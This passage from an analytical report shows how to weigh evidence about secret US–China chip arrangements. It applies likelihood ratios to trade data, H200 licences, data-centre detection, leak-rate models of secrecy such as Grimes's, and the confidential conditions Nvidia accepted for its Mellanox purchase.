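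Customs records can be compared between countries in a similar way, because one country's exports should appear in another's imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese importers had less reason than exporters to hide the trade, since the American rules do not make the trade a crime in China.

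But trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. If Malaysian servers travel through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* notes that trade through Hong Kong long made American imports from China look larger than the exports China reported. Between 2018 and 2024, the American and Chinese figures differed by only 1.3% in total, but this average hid a change in the pattern over time. Before treating the Malaysian gap as evidence of smuggling, a reader would want to know whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong or Singapore account for it, and whether the figures for unrelated goods differ as much.

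Some buyers of restricted chips appear in public documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. These shipments went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

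These quantities are tiny next to Epoch AI's 660,000. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The records are good evidence that named institutions got restricted chips, which the large estimates cannot show. But they are almost no help in estimating the total, because there is no way to know what share of purchases appears in such documents.

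### Comparing permission with delivery

The H200 shows why readers should not confuse an export licence with a sale. The figures below measure different stages of the same policy.

| Stage | When | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| The US approves sales to Chinese companies | Licensing files published in November 2026 | Nearly 580,000 chips |
| More buyers have licences, but few chips arrive | July 2026 | Negligible |
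| ByteDance and Tencent receive chips | August 2026 | About 10,000 each |
| Nvidia reports its quarterly sales of licensed chips to China | 17 November 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia says it has stopped shipping | 17 November 2026 | None expected in its forecast |

Li (2026) reported in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that the sales still faced scrutiny in Washington and Beijing. The first substantial deliveries came in August, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was approving imports case by case. James understood that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

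Three months later Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

China's import approvals explain the low chip deliveries in July without any secret American limit on sales, so the deliveries are only weak evidence of one. If few deliveries were 80% likely with such a limit and 70% likely without one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. A reader who saw only the licences might have made a different mistake and concluded that China was getting more than half a million powerful chips.

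If Nvidia received $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, its $2.4 billion in sales would cover roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 15% of the number Washington had approved. Shipments therefore probably stopped for some reason other than buyers using up their American licences. A secret American ceiling could still exist, but only if officials approved about six times as many chips as they meant to allow.

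Even this calculation does not show where the chips went. Sales to Chinese companies can include chips for their data centres in other countries, so some of the $2.4 billion worth of chips may never have entered mainland China. Judging whether China was keeping chips out would also require import records.

### Why most alarms are false

Searching for secret data centres is difficult even with a good test, because nearly all data centres are ordinary. Suppose a region has 1,000 data centres, and 2 are secret AI projects. A test based on heat and power use flags 90% of secret sites and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones.

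The test will flag 1.8 of the 2 secret sites on average. It will also flag 5% of the other 998, which is 49.9. So of about 52 flagged sites, fewer than 2 are secret:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 49.9) ≈ 3.5%

The odds calculation gives the same answer. The starting odds are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 90% ÷ 5% = 18. Multiplying them gives odds of 18 to 499, or a probability of about 3.5%. That is far higher than the initial 0.2%, but a flagged site is still almost certainly innocent.

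The share of flagged sites that are secret depends much more on how often the test flags ordinary sites than on how often it catches secret ones.

| Ordinary sites wrongly flagged | False alarms | Secret sites found, on average | Chance that a flagged site is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| 1% | about 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 1.8 | 64% |

Even if there were no secret sites, the first test would flag 50. So if an official announced that satellites had found 50 suspicious data centres in a rival country, the announcement would be almost no evidence that any of them was secret.

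The test is still useful for deciding where to look next, because it cuts the list from 1,000 sites to 52. A second test of the same quality would raise the probability for a site that failed both to about 39%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. A thermal image and an electricity bill are not independent, because an ordinary data centre that uses a lot of power also gives off a lot of heat and would look suspicious in both. Records of the owner's equipment purchases, or a visit, would add more.

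### What an agreement on verification could add

The methods described so far rely on what outsiders can see without the other government's help. Neither the Paris Call nor the published terms of the US–China arrangement gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre, but researchers have been working out what a future agreement might include.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) began with methods that governments could mostly use from outside the country being monitored, such as satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, and customs data on parts for large computing facilities. They suggested that an agreement could make satellites more useful if countries promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did in the START nuclear treaties. Countries could also cooperate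 to protect whistleblowers across borders. Wasil and colleagues noted that energy monitoring might need to be more precise to catch smaller violations.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described how inspectors could also visit suspected sites and check the design of a new data centre while it is being built, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared equipment. Cameras, which most data centres already have, could help confirm that nobody removes the chips afterwards. Companies that supply data centres could disclose what they have sold and to whom, which would help because these buildings need many specialised parts besides chips.

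In the example of 1,000 data centres, inspectors with these powers could visit all 52 flagged sites. If a visit always revealed the truth, they would clear the 50 ordinary sites and find any secret ones that the test had flagged. There would still be a 19% chance that the test had missed at least one of the two secret sites.

A treaty that required governments to declare every large AI data centre would also make violations easier to identify. An undeclared one would break the treaty whatever its chips were doing, so an analyst who found it would not have to work out what it was being used for. A refusal to admit inspectors would be stronger evidence if the government had promised to allow visits, because refusing would itself break the agreement.

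The researchers do not claim that this would uncover every secret project. Baker and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to find well-hidden data centres with strong security through inspections and similar methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some ways of looking for underground sites cannot distinguish a data centre from other construction.

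An agreement that restricted research as well as large training runs would be even harder to check, because research can leave much smaller physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for finding covert projects, monitoring declared organisations, checking declared chips, and stopping dangerous technology from spreading. It ranks them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, including how well they would work and how much privacy people would lose. The list is a guide to what governments might try, but the paper does not measure how many secret projects these mechanisms would catch.

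Detecting undisclosed behaviour may therefore depend heavily on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors among its methods, and rates them as feasible within a year. An engineer who has worked at a secret site can explain what its chips are for, which a satellite image cannot show.

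## Judging silence: whether a hidden deal would have come out

Because people who know a secret can reveal it, it is tempting to conclude that if nobody has revealed a side deal, there isn't one. That conclusion is only as good as the assumption that someone would have talked by now. In terms of odds:

likelihood ratio of silence = chance of silence if there is a deal ÷ chance of silence if there is none

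If there is no hidden deal, the chance of silence is usually close to 100%, because nobody can leak a deal that doesn't exist, although people can start false rumours. The chance of silence if there is a deal is much harder to estimate.

### When silence counts

Historians use the argument from silence when they infer that something did not happen because no source mentions it. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, gives three conditions that John Lange drew in 1966 from handbooks of historical method. There must be a document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. A White House fact sheet fails the second condition, because the White House chooses what to advertise. The State Department's monthly reports to Congress come closer to meeting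 it, since the law requires them to be complete, but auditors doubt that they are.

Duncan also discusses the Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse disappears at night and the stable dog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that the dog might have been asleep, or the thief might have drugged or fed it. The witnesses might also have missed the bark or lied about it.

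A reader who expects a hidden deal to leak is relying on officials, reporters and rivals instead of one document. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, takes up Sanford Goldberg's principle that if something were true, I would have heard about it by now. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, name Goldberg's five conditions for this inference. A source must exist, cover such matters reliably, have had enough time to report, and have stayed silent, and the listener must be in a position to receive its reports. For a side deal, this means asking whether someone knew about it, could tell, had a reason to tell, and would have been heard by now.

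Even people who help carry out a deal may not know about it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that organisers can divide the work so that few participants understand its purpose. If the Commerce Department stopped approving chip sales once they reached a secretly agreed number, most of its licensing officers might think their superiors were being cautious.

Some people may know about a hidden deal but be unable to reveal it. Pathologists in Sverdlovsk had evidence of the anthrax leak for more than a decade before foreign scientists saw it. Others may choose to stay quiet. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross lists what conspirators risk by talking, including their profits, reputation, future employment and sometimes their freedom. A chip company that dislikes a secret quota might still keep quiet about it to protect its next licence.

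Finally, the news has to reach people who see why it matters. Levy thinks Goldberg's principle works for the broad outlines of subjects that are central to public policy, but not for small details or obscure topics, which the media may not report. News of a secret military alliance between Washington and Beijing would be on every front page, while an unpublished reporting clause in an export licence might appear once in a trade newsletter. Readers also have to look for the news. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) examines when a lack of evidence for a claim counts against it, and Duncan takes from this analysis that it does when someone has actively searched. If a reader has seen only the headlines in one language, finding no mention of a side deal is weak evidence that there isn't one.

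### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

David Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon a secret would come out. His formula for a group of constant size is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here *N* is the number of people who know, *p* is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a given year, and *t* is the number of years. The chance that at least one person exposes it in a given year is φ, and the chance that it has come out after *t* years is *L*.

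Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate that would give that chance.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
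| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He then used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, because it is the most favorable to the conspirators. Even so, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

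Grimes's model implies that small groups could plausibly keep a secret, although many journalists took it to show that conspiracy theories in general are implausible. By Grimes's figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. Ross calculates that if 100 people knew a secret, the chance of exposure after a century would be about 4%. Most side deals would need far fewer people than a fake moon landing, so at this leak rate silence would be almost no evidence against them.

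Little Atoms, an online magazine, reported that several statisticians thought Grimes's mathematics was wrong. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) changed the formula for groups whose size varies over time but left the results for groups of constant size unchanged. The formula still wrongly uses φ, a probability that can never exceed 1, as the average number of leaks a year. At Grimes's rate, 411,000 people would produce an average of about 1.7 leaks a year, and the chance of exposure would reach 95% after 1.8 years, not 3.7. The difference is negligible for small groups with low leak rates.

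### Why the rate is unreliable

The most serious problem is that Grimes had only exposed secrets to work with, which also limits Deeks's survey of secret agreements. Hagen argues that we cannot know how often conspiracies fail without knowing how many have stayed hidden. Suppose 100 secret programmes each last ten years and are known to 1,000 people. If five leak, after five years on average, that makes 5 leaks in 975,000 person-years of secrecy, or about 5 per million person-years. A researcher who knew of only those five would count 5 leaks in 25,000 person-years, or 200 per million, which is about 40 times too high.

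Grimes acknowledged that this bias was possible, but replied that his other assumptions were so cautious that the true rate was probably higher than his estimate. He also argued that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed case, so using it as evidence introduces the same bias.

His other assumptions were cautious. He counted the entire staff of the NSA as knowing about PRISM, though he said the real number was probably much lower. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a rate 100 times higher. Hagen objects that an institution's size is very weak evidence of how many of its employees could expose a particular secret.

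Hagen also criticises Grimes's dates. Grimes counted the Tuskegee study from 1947, arguing that it became unethical when doctors withheld penicillin, which by then was known to work. But officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting the full 40 years lowers the estimated rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

Grimes also assumed that one leak is enough to expose a secret. His own examples suggest otherwise. In 2006, seven years before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, AT&T technician Mark Klein revealed that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he had proof. In the Tuskegee case, the doctors had published their findings in medical journals all along. A group of black professionals sent an editorial condemning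 the study to The New York Times and The Washington Post, and nothing happened. Peter Buxtun, the health service employee who exposed the study in 1972, had tried several times before.

Lastly, the model assumes that the risk of exposure never changes. In a follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes calls this "memoryless", meaning that a secret is as likely to come out in its twentieth year as in its first. With side deals, the risk probably rises when a new government opens the files or a retired negotiator writes a memoir. It may fall once the hidden term no longer matters to anyone.

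Some of these errors make Grimes's rate too high and others make it too low. The rate illustrates how the calculation works, but it does not measure how well people keep secrets.

### Fifty people for three years

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a chip agreement has an unpublished ceiling on sales. If the ceiling exists, 50 people have known about it for three years. No report of it has appeared.

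If each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 0.99. Fifty people for three years make 150 person-years:

0.99^150 ≈ 0.22

So there is a 22% chance that nobody would have revealed the ceiling if it exists, and silence is certain if it doesn't, leaving false rumours aside. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.22, which lowers the odds that the ceiling exists from 1:4 to 0.22:4, a probability of about 5%. Grimes's formula treats φ differently and gives a 31% chance of silence, which makes the final probability about 7%.

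At Grimes's leak rate of 4.09 in a million, a hidden ceiling would have a 99.94% chance of staying secret, so continued silence lowers the probability that one exists only from 20% to 19.99%.

| Yearly chance that each person reveals it | Chance of three years of silence | Probability of a hidden ceiling, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest rate) | 96% | 19% |
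| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest rate) | 99.94% | 19.99% |

The same silence can therefore be strong evidence against a hidden deal or almost none, depending on the leak rate. Readers who disagree about what the silence shows probably disagree about that rate, and it would help to argue about it directly.

Silence is also weaker evidence when an agreement is new. The US–China incident channel is only about ten weeks old. Even if 50 people knew of a secret term attached to it, and each had a 1% yearly chance of revealing it, there would be a 91% chance that none had done so yet. The silence so far would therefore lower an initial 20% estimate that such a term exists to only about 18.5%.

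### Choosing a leak rate

The first step is to count the people who could reveal the term, rather than everyone who works for the institutions involved. The count should include outsiders who might discover it by accident. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the problems at the FBI laboratory, had not taken part in them. For a ceiling on chip sales, the list might include negotiators, senior licensing officials, a few company executives and lawyers, and whoever handles their papers. For an oral promise between two presidents, it would be much shorter. Nine people, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, would have about a one in six chance of keeping a secret for 20 years, so the long silence over the missile trade of 1962 did not require extraordinary luck.

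Whether a hidden deal comes out also depends on who would gain from revealing it. Chip policy has many opponents in Washington. Members of Congress who want stricter controls can demand documents and testimony, a rival chipmaker may resent a favour to Nvidia, and officials who lost an internal argument may want to reopen it. Jensen Huang's account of the bargaining over H200 revenue came out in a congressional interview within about a year. That supports a fairly high disclosure rate for American chip deals, although it is another case we know about only because it was exposed. The estimated rate should be lower for a secret that both parties in Congress want to keep.

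Legal protection for whistleblowers is of limited help in exposing a side deal. American law protects federal employees who report wrongdoing through official channels, but generally not those who give classified papers to a newspaper. A side deal can also be legal, in which case there may be no wrongdoing to report. The government prosecuted Drake, who, according to Hagen, had gone to Congress first and turned to a reporter only after the official channels failed.

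An official in China who told a reporter about a secret term would risk prison, and the Communist Party controls the newspapers that might print the story. Levy suggests that the "I would have heard" argument can still hold under some censorship, but he doesn't say how much. Censorship in one country may not matter much for a side deal, because people in the other country also know about the deal. Suppose 30 of the 50 people who know are American, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, and 20 are Chinese, each with a 0.1% chance. If the deal exists, the chance of three years of silence is 0.99^90 × 0.999^60, or about 38%, so that silence lowers a 20% suspicion of a deal to about 9%.

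Silence in the press is better evidence against a secret US–China bargain than against a secret Chinese project. If only 50 Chinese officials and engineers knew that China was building a secret computing centre, the lower rate would apply to all of them, and three years of silence would reduce the suspicion only to 18%.

The rate should also allow for leaks that nobody believes. If the public would ignore half of all leaks, a 1% chance of talking becomes a 0.5% chance of exposure. The chance of silence in the original example then rises from 22% to 47%, and the final probability from 5% to about 11%.

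A reader who can't choose between two rates should work out the chance of silence under each and average those chances. If 1% and Grimes's 4 in a million seem equally plausible, the average chance of silence is about 61%, and the suspicion falls to 13%. Averaging the rates instead would give about 0.5% and a final probability of 11%, which overstates how informative the silence is. People who work together often share the same loyalties and fears, so if one of them is unlikely to talk, the others probably are too.

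### Silence as proof of a cover-up

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat silence as a sign that the conspirators are powerful enough to keep everyone quiet. If a leak appears, they take that as confirmation too. Probability theory does not allow this. The starting probability must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

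P(deal) = P(deal | report) × P(report) + P(deal | silence) × P(silence)

The vertical bar means "given". If a report would raise the probability of a deal, silence must lower it, because otherwise the average would be higher than the starting probability.

Suppose 20 of 100 agreements have a hidden ceiling. If 50 people know about each ceiling and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, reports would appear within three years in about 15.6 of the 20 cases. Suppose false reports also appear in 8 of the other 80. A reader who sees a report should then put the probability of a ceiling at 66%, since 15.6 of the 23.6 reports are correct. A reader who sees none should put it at about 6%, since only 4.4 of the 76.4 cases without a report have a ceiling. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each situation arises, is the original 20%.

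Believers may answer that they would expect silence, because nobody would ever leak this particular deal. Suppose the original 20% consists of a 15% chance of an ordinary deal, with a leak rate of 1%, and a 5% chance of a perfectly guarded one. After three years of silence, the chance of the perfectly guarded deal rises slightly, from 5% to 5.7%, which may be why silence can feel like confirmation. But the chance of the ordinary deal falls from 15% to 3.8%, so the chance of a deal of either kind drops from 20% to about 9%, most of which is now the perfectly guarded kind. A leak from one of the people involved would disprove the claim that nobody would ever talk.

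People who believe in a hidden deal can also explain silence by adding accomplices, the habit that made Keeley distrust some conspiracy theories. Ross replies that conspirators might deceive investigators instead of recruiting them. That is a fair point about small side deals, since a department could hide a ceiling from a congressional committee by withholding a single memo. But silence is harder to explain if the theory needs the committee, the press and the rival companies to keep the secret. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, 50 people have an 86% chance of staying silent for three years, while 500 people have only a 22% chance.

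People who suspect a cover-up often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is sound advice when nobody has looked, or when a search would probably have missed the thing anyway, but it is a bad reason to ignore a thorough search that found nothing. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used the line to answer critics of the Iraq war after no weapons of mass destruction had turned up, and Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he was wrong to do so.

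A government would probably deny a side deal whether or not it had made one, so a denial is not proof of a cover-up either. But a refusal to comment can sometimes support a suspicion. Suppose a ministry promptly denies almost every false rumour about its chip agreements but will not discuss one report. If it would refuse in 40% of cases where such a report was true and 10% of cases where it was false, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4. A flat denial would then have a ratio of 60/90, or about 0.67, and would count against the report. It helps to write down both ratios before asking the ministry, because any answer can easily seem suspicious afterwards.

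## Combining the evidence: two worked cases from US–China chip policy

After looking for a text, comparing the official accounts, tracing the press reports and considering the silence, a reader will have several pieces of evidence, which may point in different directions. Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios is easier than choosing which explanations to compare and noticing when two pieces of evidence are really the same one.

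In the first case, Nvidia made undisclosed promises to China's market regulator that have since partly become public, so we can check the method's conclusions against what was revealed. In the second, nobody outside the US and Chinese governments knows whether Washington promised Beijing a freeze on new technology controls. The probabilities in both cases are illustrative.

### The procedure

1. Write down the rival explanations, including the dull ones. They should not overlap, and together they should cover every possibility. "They made a secret promise" and "they did not" are often too few, because a government that holds back for its own reasons can look just like one that is keeping a promise.

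2. Note what each explanation predicts before going through the evidence. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a favourite explanation predicted whatever turned up.

3. Estimate how likely each piece of evidence is under each explanation. If there are more than two explanations, multiply the probability of each by its estimate, then divide each result by their total.

4. Group evidence that shares an origin, and count each group once.

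5. Repeat the calculation with other figures that a reasonable person might choose, and report the range.

6. Name the findings that would change the result.

### Evidence that shares an origin

Two pieces of evidence combine like this:

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

A second report can add little evidence if it relies on the same source as the first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chip agreement has a hidden ceiling, and a newspaper report of one has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second newspaper then interviews the same official. The official will probably repeat the story whether or not it is true, say in 90% of cases if it is true and 80% if it is false, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Together the two reports raise the probability to 46%, whereas two independent reports would have raised it to 69%.

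Grouping evidence by claim is better than grouping it by article, because one article can draw on several sources. In the CBS investigation of Nvidia discussed below, the account of a secret condition comes from a congressman's summary of testimony. The evidence about Chinese computing clusters comes from company filings, which are not evidence of the secret condition.

### Nvidia and Mellanox: the view in 2020

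Nvidia needed Chinese approval to buy Mellanox because the Israeli company, whose equipment links servers at high speed, had large sales in China. On 16 April 2020, China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved the $6.9 billion purchase with seven conditions.

Reports from the time confirm that the regulator published only five of the seven conditions. Conventus Law (2020) and Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) both set out those five and noted that the other two were confidential. Akin Gump's legal analysis, *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), added that the regulator had never redacted commitments in this way before. The notice was still on the regulator's website in December 2024, when a Global Times reporter found it and also counted seven conditions (倪, in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*).

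The published conditions barred Nvidia from making customers buy its chips and Mellanox's equipment together, and from giving worse service or prices to those who bought only one. They also required Nvidia to keep supplying China with both.

An outsider in 2020 therefore knew for certain that there were hidden terms, but not what they were. There were three main possibilities:

- The hidden conditions contained only routine business details, such as prices or deadlines.
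- At least one of them limited the movement of Mellanox's technology or staff to the United States.
- They contained some other term that would matter to American policy, such as priority for Chinese state customers.

We start with a 30% probability that a hidden term was important, the figure used earlier for agreements in general. We assign only 2 of those 30 percentage points to a limit on moving Mellanox, because an outsider could have imagined many other important terms.

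The redaction was some evidence that the hidden term was important. Partners at Akin Gump suggested at the time that the secrecy might be "for national security reasons", according to China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026). Suppose a regulator would take this unusual step for 30% of important terms and 10% of routine ones. The probability of an important hidden term then rises from 30% to 56%, but the probability of a limit on moving Mellanox rises only from 2% to about 4%. A reader could reasonably have suspected that the redaction hid something important, but would have had almost no idea what it was.

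### After the disclosure to investors

Nvidia did not tell investors about the agreement for more than three years, according to CBS News. China Money Network, retelling the CBS investigation, reports that the company's filings described duties to keep supplying China with its chips and to obey "applicable U.S. export controls".

This was useful to investors because the two duties could conflict, and they did when Washington banned more of Nvidia's chips. But anyone who had read the Chinese decision already knew about the duty to supply. The filings left out some terms, and that omission was the only new evidence about them.

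The omission was weak evidence that the hidden term was routine. A company has more reason to tell investors about an important term than a trivial one, but a confidential promise to a regulator may prevent it from doing so. If Nvidia would have stayed silent about 60% of important hidden terms and 90% of routine ones, its silence lowers the probability that the term was important from 56% to 46%. In hindsight this adjustment went the wrong way, which can happen even when the reasoning is sound.

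In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken Chinese anti-monopoly law in connection with the purchase. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reported that the announcement came during trade talks in Madrid. The announcement might have meant that Nvidia had broken a hidden condition, but Beijing also had a reason to pressure Washington that week. Readers could learn almost nothing from it about what the hidden conditions were.

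### December 2026: ten stories and one witness

Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, also discussed Mellanox in his sworn interview with two House committees on 2 December 2026. That evening, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement that Teter had revealed a secret agreement "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The committees released the 183-page transcript five days later.

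At least ten news stories followed within a week:

- The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US* relied on Moolenaar's statement.
- Shalev (2026), in *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*, used the statement and Senate testimony by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.
- CBS used the statement and Chinese company records.
- Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) quoted the transcript, and the Deccan Chronicle carried the same report.
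- Primack (2026), in *Nvidia's secret deal with China*, an Axios article, used the transcript and the CBS investigation.
- Four others retold the CBS investigation: China Money Network, Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026), the Hebrew-language הלפרין (2026), in *הסכם חשאי*, and The Jerusalem Post's *'Secret' Nvidia-China deal for Mellanox reportedly included thousands of GPUs*.

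In all of this reporting, the account of what the hidden condition required traces back to Teter. If a reader gave each story a likelihood ratio of 3 and treated them as independent, ten stories would multiply the odds by 59,049 and turn a 3% suspicion into near certainty. The same calculation would make the reader just as certain if the ten stories had repeated an anonymous rumour.

Teter's statement deserves a high likelihood ratio by itself, because he was under oath, he was in a position to know, and the admission embarrassed his company. Suppose there was a 50% chance that he would describe such a condition if it existed, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that he would describe it by mistake if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, which raises the probability of a limit on moving Mellanox from 3% to 97%.

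Huang gave some further support the next day, when Senator Jim Banks read him Moolenaar's sentence. "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement", Huang answered, according to Shalev. He had good reason to correct a false description of the promise, but objected only to the word "secret". His answer is not fully independent of Teter's, since the two men work for the same company and may have prepared together. A ratio of 3 seems generous enough, and raises the probability to 99%.

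| Evidence so far | Routine details only | A limit on moving Mellanox to the US | Some other important term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions are hidden | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| The regulator had not redacted commitments before | 44% | 4% | 52% |
| Nvidia's filings left the hidden terms out | 54% | 3% | 43% |
| Teter's testimony | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Huang's answer | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

The result depends mostly on the chance that Teter was mistaken. If that chance were ten times higher, the final figure would be about 90%. Any reasonable change to the starting probability would have a smaller effect.

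### Technology, engineers or production

It is much less certain what Nvidia actually promised, because people have described it in different ways.

| Who | What they say about the promise |
|---|---|
| Teter, quoted by Associated Press | China did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get |
| Moolenaar | Nvidia agreed "not to onshore critical technology" |
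| Axios | Nvidia promised to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel and not relocate them to the US |
| Trade experts, cited by China Money Network | Nvidia promised not to move production from Israel |
| Huang, to the Senate | He did not say what the agreement required, but Nvidia "wanted to keep the engineers in Israel" |

If Nvidia had hired Americans in California to design the next generation of Mellanox equipment, it would have kept a promise about Israeli engineers but might have broken one about technology. Teter's quoted words do not establish which promise Nvidia made, because they describe what China was worried about and may not match the wording of the condition. According to Axios, he also admitted that he did not understand why China wanted the condition.

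Moolenaar's version is the most damaging to Nvidia. He was campaigning for new export control legislation and called for it in the same statement. He also described the agreement as one with the Chinese Communist Party, although Nvidia had dealt with a market regulator. Yet people have begun to treat his wording as the text of the condition. China Money Network writes that the provision "said" Nvidia had agreed not to onshore critical technology, and the trade experts seem to have been interpreting Moolenaar's words.

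The story also changed in other ways as it spread. In the Hebrew headline, Nvidia promises not to take Mellanox out of Israel, which would rule out moving it to any country. One sentence in Globes has a stray "not", so that Nvidia pledges "not to keep" the technology in Israel.

Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026) offers an unusually direct way to estimate how far to trust the chairman's wording. It compared 32 statements by lawmakers about Teter's interview with the transcript. It judged 12 to be confirmed and 14 to be right in part or in substance but not as worded. Three were not in the transcript, three could not be checked, and none was flatly contradicted. Of the 29 that could be checked, about 90% were at least partly right, but only 41% were right as worded.

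Those grades are one publisher's judgement, but they suggest a starting probability of about 41% that Moolenaar described the condition accurately. Teter's use of the word "technology" supports his account, while Axios's reading of the same transcript counts against it. About even odds seem fair until someone publishes the condition itself.

Huang's objection to the word "secret" is partly right. The existence of two confidential conditions had been public since April 2020, so CBS exaggerated when its headline called the agreement "hidden from the U.S. until last week". But their contents were secret in any ordinary sense, and "non-public" is a milder word for the same thing. By the definition used here, the conditions were a side deal, even though the regulator announced that it was withholding some conditions.

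### What the agreement enabled

CBS opened its report by saying that the agreement had helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia chips. A later, more careful passage, quoted by Axios, says the pact "did not help" those companies obtain the highly sensitive chips banned in China, but that they could link less powerful chips with Mellanox equipment to speed up their AI projects. One of the Jerusalem Post's headlines nevertheless described Beijing as buying "thousands of top chips".

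The company records show that Chinese firms linked chips in this way. In May 2024, Greattown, which is majority-owned by a Chinese state fund, disclosed a cluster of about 1,000 H800s connected by an Nvidia/Mellanox network. Another filing describes hundreds of H800s in Shanghai servers, delivered just after the United States banned sales of that chip to China in late 2023. The records do not show when the chips entered China, so these purchases may have been legal.

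Chinese clusters with Mellanox networks are also weak evidence that the agreement made much difference. Mellanox earned $372 million of its $1.3 billion revenue in China in 2019, before Nvidia owned it, and would probably have kept selling there without the agreement. If such clusters were 90% likely with the agreement and 80% likely without it, finding them would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

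The duty to keep supplying China was one of the five conditions that the regulator published in 2020, while the secret promise was about where Mellanox's technology or engineers would be. Several reports confuse the two, which makes it sound as if the clusters resulted from a secret term.

The secret promise could still have mattered if it kept Mellanox products beyond the reach of American law. Teter said it made no difference to export controls. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that any deal giving China leverage over Nvidia was a national security problem for the United States, which could be true even if no extra chips reached China.

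Several other things remain unknown:

- Only one of the two confidential conditions has been described in public, and nobody has published the exact words of either.
- It is not clear whether Nvidia had told any American officials about them privately.
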